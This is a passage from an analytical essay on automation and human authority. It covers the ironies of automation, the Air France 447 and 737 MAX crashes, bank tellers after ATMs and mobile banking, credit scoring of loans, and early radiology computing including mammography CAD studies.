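Monitoring is also hard. Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. A good control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. If a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people do, people cannot check each decision as it happens.

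Bainbridge recommended regular manual practice and simulators, but warned that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

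Early numerically controlled machines were so unreliable that their operators often had to step in, which kept them in practice and avoided some of these problems. An airline pilot, by contrast, can fly with a working autopilot for years without facing a serious emergency.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the protection against stalling stopped working. The captain had just left for a rest break, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until its wings lost lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

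The French accident investigators found that neither co-pilot had practised flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This closely matches Bainbridge's point about takeover. The automation flew the aircraft during the easy part of the cruise, and control returned to the pilots in a situation they had not been trained for. The captain came back about a minute and a half later and had to make sense of contradictory information. The crew never recognised the stall, which they should have countered by lowering the nose.

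The design made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings needed for the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose and the aircraft gained speed, the warning started again, as if the correct action had caused the problem. The two pilots' control sticks also moved independently, so neither could feel what the other was doing.

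Other parts of Bainbridge's argument fit less well. The crew were alerted to the disconnection immediately, so they had not missed a fault during a long watch. Other crews had also lost their speed readings at cruising height and kept control, so automation had not made the task impossible. Airlines could fix the gap in training, and regulators later required more simulator practice in recovering from stalls.

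### The 737 MAX and the moral crumple zone

The Air France pilots had full control of their aircraft but misunderstood what it was doing. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to counteract a system that Boeing had not told them about. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

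In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the MCAS software on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than twenty times using the switches on his control wheel, but each time the software could start again a few seconds later. He then handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the previous night. They reached their destination after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, which Bloomberg reported an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat had told them how to do. If so, a third person made the difference, though one flight is too little evidence to settle the argument over crew size.

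Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and pointed pilots to the existing procedure for cutting the power. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut it. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the manual wheel, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Telling pilots about the system was not enough, because the override did not work in the conditions where they needed it.

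A US congressional investigation published in 2020 traced much of this to Boeing's assumptions and commercial aims. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The captain's legal authority had not changed, but Boeing had an incentive to withhold some of the knowledge and practice that captains needed to exercise it. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required simulator training and software that compared two sensors and could not overpower the pilots.

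The first public explanations nevertheless put much of the blame on the crews. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures, and a senior member of Congress suggested that American-trained pilots would have coped. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator who had little control over a technology can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation. Air France 447 is one of its examples.

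Her argument is consistent with operators making mistakes, and the Air France pilots clearly did. Blame can also move back to the manufacturer, as it did with the 737 MAX. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over what it had told the FAA about MCAS. But this followed two crashes, recovered flight recorders and several official investigations. An operator whose mistake kills nobody is unlikely to get an inquiry on that scale.

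### The dispute over single-pilot flight

Aircraft makers and airlines have since explored removing one of the last two pilots, but the law currently prevents this. *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that international rules require at least two pilots on large commercial aircraft, and that British legislation contains the same requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied a proposal to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rested, and a more ambitious one to have a single pilot for the whole flight. According to EASA's report on the experiments, researchers tested the first proposal in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024, measuring pilots' workload, awareness and decision-making in normal flight and after failures.

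The agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. One problem was detecting whether a lone pilot had become incapacitated or drowsy. A resting pilot might also need time to become fully alert after waking, which would matter in an emergency as short as Air France 447. A lone pilot would have nobody to cross-check decisions, and leaving the controls to use the toilet would also raise a safety question.

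This finding does not show that single-pilot flight is dangerous, and EASA limits it to present cockpit designs. The agency has not ruled out single-pilot flight in the longer term, but it first wants manufacturers to prove new technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness, on flights that still have two pilots. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

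Pilots' organisations welcomed the result. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association took it to mean that the idea had stalled for now. The International Transport Workers' Federation is campaigning for two pilots at every stage of every flight, and its *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews cost-cutting presented as innovation. Unions made a similar safety case for keeping the flight engineer in 1981 and lost. Their members' jobs are again at stake, whereas EASA does not represent pilots and had set out to explore whether smaller crews were feasible, so its conclusion carries more weight.

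Smaller jets have long flown with one pilot, but in September 2026 the FAA, the American regulator, withdrew an exemption that had allowed a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. It cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption had lasted 40 years, and its withdrawal affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). A month later, the FAA's administrator supported looking for another way to let one pilot fly them, possibly through a supplemental type certificate, which approves changes to an existing aircraft design (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

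## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking, 1970 to 2026

Airline pilots kept their jobs partly because the law required two of them in the cockpit. Bank tellers had no such legal protection, and anyone with a high school diploma could learn the work in about a month. American banks still employed roughly as many tellers in 2010 as before cash machines became common, but the number fell steeply after that. Economists and bloggers often cite the earlier stability as evidence that automation need not destroy jobs, though the usual explanation for it relies on inconsistent figures.

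### The usual account

A bank installed the first American cash machine, or ATM, on Long Island in 1969, according to the Conversable Economist blog. Customers took time to accept the machines. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) describes a Citibank branch in Queens in 1977 where most people preferred to queue for a teller. Banks had good reason to persist, because a transaction cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter. The United States had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by the mid-2010s.

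Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gave the best-known explanation of why tellers survived the cash machine. He wrote that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services. The economist David Autor gave much the same explanation in a passage that Oks quotes, but added that deregulation had also encouraged banks to open branches.

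### Why the arithmetic falls short

Some versions of the story, including Oks's, start from 21 tellers per branch. Keeping the same number of tellers employed would require 62% more branches if tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, and 54% more if they fell from 20 to 13. With 43% more branches, employment would drop by 11% in the first case and 7% in the second, so the growth in branches alone cannot explain why the number of tellers held steady.

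Both figures seem to come from *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), and neither is quite the right measure for the story. The fall from 20 to 13 is in all branch employees, including managers and loan officers. Tellers alone could not have been that numerous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 607,960 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* (2007), when the country had fewer than 100,000 bank branches, or about six tellers per branch. Some of the fall may therefore have been among other staff.

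The 43% rise covers only commercial banks, and runs to 2006 instead of 2004. Savings associations, which compete with banks for deposits, cut their branch numbers substantially over the same period. Hannan and Hanweck counted both kinds of institution together and found that urban branches rose by only 13%. Many of the banks' additional branches replaced savings branches, in some cases because a bank had bought the association that ran them.

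These purchases could also have lowered the average number of staff per bank branch without any job losses, since urban savings branches had only about 13 employees in 1988. If a bank with 100 branches of 20 employees each bought 40 savings branches of 13 each, its average would fall to 18.

Credit unions, which are financial cooperatives owned by their members, widen the mismatch. The national totals include their tellers, but Hannan and Hanweck's branch figures leave out their branches.

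*Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. However, Vanguard's chief economist describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 (Schickling, 2026, *Vanguard Chief Economist*). If both are right, most of the growth happened in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that the machines created teller jobs, though the later stability does show that they did not eliminate the occupation.

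### How much deregulation contributed

Many American states once restricted where a bank could open branches or how many it could have. They relaxed these rules mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, as cash machines were spreading, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Cash machines did not legally count as branches, which gave banks an extra reason to install them while the restrictions lasted.

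Hannan and Hanweck followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 and allowed for differences in population, income and competition. Permission to open branches anywhere in a state was associated with about 10% more branches in urban markets and 5% more in rural ones. In Illinois, which had been quite restrictive, the number of banking offices grew 66% between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27% for commercial banks nationally. Urban branches rose 13% in total over the study period, but deregulation must have added less than 10% nationally, because that estimate applies only to places whose rules changed during the study.

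Population and income were probably more important. In urban markets, Hannan and Hanweck associate a 10% rise in population with 7% more branches, and a 10% rise in real income per person with 6% more. Between 1988 and 2005 the American population grew by 21% and total real disposable income by almost 66%. Applying the urban estimates to that growth gives

1.21^0.7 × (1.66/1.21)^0.6 ≈ 1.38,

or 38% more branches, about three times the actual rise. This is a rough calculation, because the estimates come from differences between local markets and leave out nationwide trends. It does suggest that banks could have opened the extra branches without any help from cash machines.

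Cash machines may still have contributed to the growth in branches. Branch staffing fell fastest in the markets where branch numbers grew fastest, which fits the idea that cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more. Hannan and Hanweck do not claim that one caused the other. There is therefore much better evidence that teller jobs survived the arrival of cash machines than that the machines preserved those jobs by leading banks to open more branches.

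### Counting the tellers who remain

Oks reports that the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives a total of 339,200 jobs in 2025. Both figures can be right despite the large gap, because they come from different surveys and cover different groups of workers.

| Year | All teller jobs | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
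| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2022 | 352,440 | 164,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The totals come from a survey of employers, except for 2025. The full-time figures, published in FRED's *Employed full time*, come from a survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than twice as many teller jobs in 2022 as Oks gives for that year.

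Part-time work explains some of the difference. Data USA's *Tellers* puts the total number of tellers at 248,195 in 2024, when 173,000 worked full time, which suggests that about 75,000 worked part time. The remaining gap of roughly 90,000 probably comes from how the surveys classify and count people. An employer may report someone as a teller who would describe the job differently to an interviewer, and a survey of employers counts a person with two teller jobs twice.

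The employer count of tellers fell by 44% from 2007 to 2023, and the number of full-time tellers fell by 52%. The decline then paused, and full-time employment rose by 20,000 between 2023 and 2025.

The mismatch may also affect the evidence on cash machines. Bessen's chart of teller employment combines household census data with the survey of employers. If employers already reported more tellers than households did, switching from one source to the other could have hidden a fall or exaggerated a rise.

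### Whether smartphones caused the decline

Oks argues that cash machines took over tasks within a system that still depended on branches, so banks found other work for the tellers. Smartphones removed the reason to visit a branch. In his view, a technology displaces far more workers by making their tasks unnecessary than by performing those tasks.

Surveys of households support a large part of this. Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where's The Bank?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, cite these figures from the agency that insures American bank deposits:

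| Main way of banking | Households in 2013 | Households in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 5.5% | 48.3% |
| Online | 33.2% | 19.8% |
| Teller | 33.3% | 15.1% |
| Cash machine | 24.4% | 13.8% |

Most customers still visited branches after online banking became common. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), over 70% of households banked online in 2016, yet about 84% of those with an account had visited a branch of their main bank within the year. Phones let customers deposit a cheque by photographing it, which most home computers could not easily do. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits the Check 21 Act of 2003 with helping to make such deposits possible.

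The timing of mobile banking fits the start of the decline less well. In 2013 only one household in eighteen used it as their main way of banking, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* (2011) had already recorded 10% fewer tellers than in 2007. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, also shows that branch closures exceeded openings every year from 2010. Oks dismisses the financial crisis as a cause because there were almost as many full-time tellers in 2010 as in 2007. The Bureau's 2011 figures, which come from employers, make that argument less convincing, and the crisis probably explains some of the early losses.

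Low interest rates may also explain part of the decline in branches. Banks profit from deposits by paying savers less than the market rate. When market rates are close to zero, that margin almost disappears, so branches earn little from collecting deposits. Rates stayed very low for years after the crisis. But low rates cannot explain the whole decline, because banks were still closing more branches than they opened in 2023, after rates had risen sharply.

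Branch closures account for less of the fall in teller numbers than Oks's argument suggests. Adams and Sherlund count 94,725 bank and savings branches in 2014 and 76,742 in 2024, a fall of 19%. Credit unions kept about 20,000 branches throughout, so the combined fall was about 16%. Data USA's count of tellers fell by 38% over the same decade, which took the average from about 3.5 tellers per branch to 2.6. On these figures, closures explain a little over a third of the decline, and the rest came from employing fewer tellers at the branches that stayed open.

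Smartphones may also have reduced branch staffing, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer people at the counter. But the reduction could instead come from better cash machines, or from banks giving counter work to employees with other titles. Two-thirds of households still used a teller at some point in 2023, so branches were still useful, though less necessary than before. Adams and Sherlund also found that the average distance to the nearest branch grew by at most 0.28 miles, depending on how densely populated the area was, so many of the closed branches evidently had another one nearby.

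### Which branches banks closed

The most detailed test of the causes is Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, which covers openings and closures from 2001 to 2023. It asks how much a branch's deposits are worth to the bank. The answer depends on β, the share of a rise in market interest rates that the bank has to pass on to its depositors. Leaving out running costs, and assuming that the deposits drain away over ten years and that the long-term interest rate is 2.5%, the value of each dollar of deposits is

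(1 − β) × [1 − 1/(1.025)^10] ≈ (1 − β) × 0.219.

Deposits of $100 are worth about $17.50 to the bank if customers rarely move their money and β is 0.2, but only about $13.10 if customers shop around for better rates and β is 0.4.

Banks do not publish β for each branch, so the study predicts it from the age, income, education and investments of people living nearby. It compares branches of the same bank in the same year, so national interest rates and the bank's spending on technology cannot explain the differences. Banks were more likely to close branches where depositors were well educated and owned shares. These people are also more likely to bank by phone or online, and mobile phone location data showed that their visits to branches fell more between 2019 and 2021. In the most recent period, banks closed about 5% of branches a year in the areas most sensitive to interest rates and less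 than 2% in the least sensitive.

These results support Oks's view that technology drove the closures, but they add a second mechanism. Mobile banking saves customers a trip to the branch and also makes it easier for them to move their savings to a bank that pays more interest. Even a busy branch can lose much of its value if its customers move their savings elsewhere.

The study explains which branches a bank closes better than how many it closes in total. Because it compares branches of the same bank, it can't measure the effect of anything that affected them all equally, such as near-zero interest rates or the pandemic's overall effect. It also infers digital banking use largely from who lives nearby. Some of the missing evidence comes from abroad. Narayanan and colleagues note that phone payments spread faster in many other countries than in the United States, and that branches per person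 fell twice as fast in the European Union.

Oks's contrast between the cash machine and the phone is therefore broadly right about visits to the counter. But he overstates the phone's role, since the decline began before most people banked on their phones, and laws, interest rates and the pandemic also affected its pace.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects teller employment to fall by another 13% between 2025 and 2035, to 294,500. It cites mobile deposits, more capable cash machines, and video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several branches. The decline would be much slower than in the previous decade.

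Schickling and Oks both apply this history to AI. Schickling thinks AI is still in its cash-machine phase, in which it helps workers with particular tasks. Oks expects the larger job losses when firms reorganise themselves around AI. The history of tellers gives some support to both views, but it is a poor guide to timing, because banks took decades to get from the first cash machines to the phone app and AI is developing much faster.

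### From counting cash to meeting sales targets

A teller's authority was always narrow. Before cashing a cheque, a teller checks the customer's identity and balance. A cash machine makes similar checks by reading the card and looking up the account on the bank's computer. Selling bank products required more judgement about people, which should have made tellers harder to replace, but it didn't give them much more power to decide, because managers chose the products and set the targets.

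Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, became the best-known example. It pressed branches to sell each customer as many products as possible, with a long-standing goal of eight per household. Employees who could not find enough willing customers opened accounts without permission, sometimes by moving customers' money or inventing email addresses. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. A year later it estimated that employees might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts.

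Wells Fargo had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice by the time of its 2016 settlement, and its chief executive at first blamed dishonest employees. Many of these employees had broken the law, but they had little say over the targets that made honest work difficult. This resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described in aviation, in which blame falls on people with little control over the system. As with the 737 MAX, some of the blame later shifted to people with more control. The chief executive resigned and later accepted a lifetime ban from banking, and in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

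Banks have since combined much of the teller's work with sales in jobs such as "universal banker". Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, reports that these jobs require more knowledge of lending and more skill in selling. They paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s, but median pay is now around $52,000. Almost two-thirds of tellers get a promotion within three years, but often only to senior teller, and just 4% reach higher-paid roles such as loan officer.

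Tellers' median hourly wage rose from $11.02 in 2007 to $20.69 in 2025, a real gain of about a fifth after consumer price inflation of roughly 55%. Autor and Thompson predict this combination of fewer jobs and higher pay when automation removes the easier tasks. The tellers' case is weak evidence for their theory, because wages rose quickly in many low-paid American jobs after the pandemic.

### Loan officers and credit scores

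Loan officers had more authority to lose. They traditionally interviewed applicants, checked their income and references, and judged their character. An officer who had worked in a town for years might know which shopkeepers always paid late and which had just had a bad season. Officers could often approve loans up to a certain size themselves.

Credit scoring replaced much of the loan officer's judgement with statistics. A lender takes the records of past borrowers, finds which characteristics went with missed payments, and gives each characteristic a number of points. The lender then uses the total to rank new applicants by risk and chooses a cut-off. Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders, released software that assessed whole mortgage applications. Loan officers increasingly collected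 information for a system that made the recommendation. Many lenders still allowed officers to override the score, but limited and monitored how often they did so.

In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) examined how loan officers used their remaining discretion. At the bank they studied, the score alone determined whether an applicant qualified, but officers entered the information behind it and earned more by making more loans. When an application fell just short of the cut-off, officers were more likely to change the entries and run the score again. When the bank moved the cut-off, the repeated attempts shifted to applications near the new one. Loans that had needed more attempts were also more likely to default, which suggests that officers were often manipulating the information rather than correcting mistakes.

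These officers had lost formal authority over the decision but kept some real authority, because the system depended on what they typed. Machinists had used the override dial in a similar way, but their corrections often saved the part, whereas the officers' discretion made the bank's decisions worse. The officers had a financial reason to ignore their doubts, so the study does not show that a loan officer's judgement is worthless.

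Small businesses are hard to assess from standard records, so lenders have traditionally relied on long relationships with them. Nguyen (2019), cited by Adams and Sherlund, found that small-business lending fell after mergers led banks to close branches, which suggests that a score could not fully replace the judgement of the people who had worked there. However, Narayanan and colleagues found that local demand for loans had little influence on which branches banks closed. They argue that electronic payments now give lenders much of the information that once required a banker nearby.

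## Radiology's first computers: CT, digital images and computer-aided detection, 1970s to 2018

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, went through three rounds of computing before today's AI systems. Hospitals began installing CT scanners in the 1970s and replaced film with digital images around 2000. From 1998, American clinics could also use software that marked possible cancers on mammograms (breast X-rays). Unlike loan officers, radiologists kept the formal right to decide throughout, but CT scanners and the marking software both affected how much they controlled in practice.

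### One scanner, two hospitals

Computed tomography (CT) takes X-rays of the body from many angles, and a computer combines them into cross-sections. A trained technologist, who is not a doctor, usually operates the scanner, and a radiologist interprets the pictures. Radiologists traditionally also had authority over how each scan was carried out.

Stephen Barley, who studies how people work in organisations, shadowed doctors and technologists at two Massachusetts hospitals before their CT scanners arrived and for almost nine months after the scanners started running. He sorted their conversations into recurring patterns, such as a technologist asking for directions or a doctor taking over the controls, and tracked what share of the operating decisions the doctors made. He published the results in 1986, and Black, Carlile and Repenning retold and extended them in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise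 and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (2004).

The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred two technologists who did not. The radiologist explained what he wanted, the technologists showed that they were competent, and by the end of the third week they were starting to solve problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists now knew more about the machine than the doctors in charge of them. They taught the doctors discreetly, and some doctors asked them what a scan showed, although interpreting scans was supposed to be the doctors' job. The radiologists became anxious and hostile, and sometimes blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. Eventually they withdrew to their office and left the routine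 scanning decisions to the technologists.

The other hospital, Urban, recruited an experienced radiologist and paired him with one of its own who had kept up with the research. Its eight technologists had worked only with other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders, usually without explaining them. They sometimes contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists could see no method to learn from, so they kept asking what to do, and the doctors concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks the doctors stayed away to encourage independence, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions, and two weeks later the doctors came back.

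Urban's technologists gained more say only when the hospital transferred the four technologists the doctors considered least competent and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. The new radiologists readily asked for help, and the two groups often worked out a scan together. Even so, doctors kept more control at Urban than at Suburban throughout the 37 weeks Barley observed.

The technology and the formal ranks were much the same in both places, so they cannot explain the difference. Barley attributed it to how much each group knew relative to the other. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which real authority goes to whoever has the information. The model does not cover what happened in Urban's early weeks, when the way the doctors used their authority stopped the technologists from acquiring the information.

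Black and colleagues turned this feedback into a computer simulation, in which people gain knowledge by running scans and that knowledge affects who runs the next one. The simulated hospital benefited soonest when doctors and technologists had similar skill in operating the machine. The simulation relies on Barley's own observations, so it shows that his explanation is coherent but does not test it on other hospitals. The authority that shifted at Suburban was limited to producing the scans, and radiologists still made the diagnoses.

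### Digital images and the demand for scans

Film was slow to handle because staff had to develop it, file it and carry it to whoever needed it. Digital systems put the image on a screen as soon as the scan was finished. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that output per radiologist at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the hospital giving up film. Scanners were getting faster at about the same time, so digital images may not explain the whole increase.

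An increase on this scale could have left many radiologists without enough work, but imaging per 1,000 insured American patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, mainly because each visit to a doctor led to more scans. If radiologists everywhere had become 27% more productive, the higher volume of imaging would have required 1.60/1.27 = 1.26 times as many radiologists per insured patient, or 0.81 times as many if they had become 98% more productive. The comparison is rough because it combines productivity figures from one Canadian hospital with a national American average, but it suggests that new demand absorbed most of the productivity gain, and possibly all of it.

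Demand grew partly because results came sooner. Mousa reports that the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from the emergency department, and from 84 hours to 35 for those admitted. A scan is worth ordering for many more patients when the report arrives before the doctor has to make a decision. Whole-body CT, which doctors had once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common for trauma patients.

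The elasticity argument also applies to waiting time, so shorter waits could make scans more attractive even if the fee stayed the same. Scanning also grew because American clinics usually earn more when they scan more, and because some doctors order scans to protect themselves against lawsuits.

### Why clinics bought computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. The software searched a digitised mammogram for suspicious patterns and marked them, but it did not judge whether a marked spot was cancer. The radiologist was supposed to read the images first, then check the marks and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The software was meant to catch what a tired or hurried radiologist had overlooked.

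Computer-aided detection looked useful in tests on selected images. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases that included 31 cancers missed at an earlier screening. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. But they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%, so part of the improvement may have come from recalling more women.

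Clinics were slow to adopt the software until they were paid to use it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, raised its payment in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Mousa gives the same share for 2010, but the data are from 2008.

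Insurers paid clinics for using the software, whether or not it helped. Installing it could cost more than $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 extra per mammogram, and many private insurers paid more than $20. At those rates, a clinic that read 5,000 mammograms a year for Medicare patients and 5,000 for privately insured patients would earn about $135,000 a year from the software. Patients bore the risk of unnecessary tests.

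A clinic could also hardly tell from its own results whether the software worked. Screening finds about four cancers in every 1,000 women, so a clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year finds about 40. If the software raised the share of cancers found by a few percentage points, the clinic would find one or two more a year, too few to distinguish from chance. The fee was certain and immediate, but measuring the benefit would take hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

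Money was probably not the only motive. In *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010) thought that radiologists had adopted the software to find more cancers. They found a fairly small difference between private offices, which used it for 81% of screening mammograms, and hospitals, which used it for 70%. Having two people read every mammogram also catches missed cancers, but most practices lacked the money and staff for this, the radiologist Matthew Gromet told AuntMinnie (*Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*). Still, use was so low before Medicare raised its payment for the software, which suggests that payment mattered a great deal.

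### Results in ordinary clinics

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton, of the University of California, Davis, published a study of the software in everyday use. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics started using the software during that period. The team used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

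| At the seven clinics | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer whom radiologists recalled (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Women without cancer whom radiologists cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Radiologists recalled more healthy women, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The small improvements in finding cancer could easily have been due to chance. More of the cancers they found were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The software was good at marking the specks of calcium that often accompany these cells. The ASCO Post reports an estimate that the software cost Medicare $278.6 million over several years, including $163.4 million for the extra fee. Most of the rest paid for follow-up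 tests and for treating ductal carcinoma in situ.

Only 156 of the women screened with the software in Fenton's study had cancer, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The clinics had used the software for an average of 18 months, so their radiologists may still have been learning to use it, although leaving out the first three months did not change the results.

Other studies were more favourable. Gromet found that a single reader caught more cancers with the software and recalled only slightly more women. A British randomised trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), found that one reader with the software detected about as many cancers as two readers without it. The trial had no group with one reader and no software, so it measured the software's own contribution only indirectly.

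Lehman and colleagues addressed the main weaknesses of the American evidence. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Lehman's team did not find the extra false alarms that Fenton's study had, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of the marks, but they also found no measurable benefit from the software.

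More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution, because this was a subgroup and the radiologists might have used the software for harder cases. They also estimated that the extra payments cost American insurers and patients more than $400 million a year.

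Fenton responded in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* by urging Congress to end Medicare's extra payment for CAD and wait for large real-world studies before paying for new technologies. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018, according to Mousa, 11 years after Fenton's study and 20 years after the software's approval. The evidence concerns older software, and newer AI systems have done better in mammography trials.

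### How a missing mark affected expert readers

The software's false marks could lead to unnecessary tests, and its failure to mark a cancer could persuade a radiologist that the woman was healthy. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how mammogram readers responded when the software missed a cancer.

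The researchers gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, together with the software's marks. All the readers worked in breast screening and had used the software in an earlier trial. Without telling them, the researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking only the wrong places or by marking nothing. The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, which was so low that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. They therefore showed the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

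| What the software had done | Cancers recalled by readers who saw its output | Cancers recalled by readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest where the software had marked nothing. The researchers suggest that some readers searched less carefully when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed something odd and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The second possibility is harder to prevent, because telling readers to look carefully does not help if they have already seen the abnormality. The readers had been told to examine the films before looking at the marks.

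The readers had good reason to trust a blank result. The software put marks on most healthy women's mammograms, so a film with none was relatively unusual and reassuring. In each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, only one or two cancers had no marks, compared with 6 to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and some readers did not notice that blank results were no longer reliable. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

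The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Leaving these out narrows the overall gap to 61% against 73%, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. Software in normal use would miss a much smaller share of cancers, so the total harm would be smaller even if readers reacted the same way to each miss.

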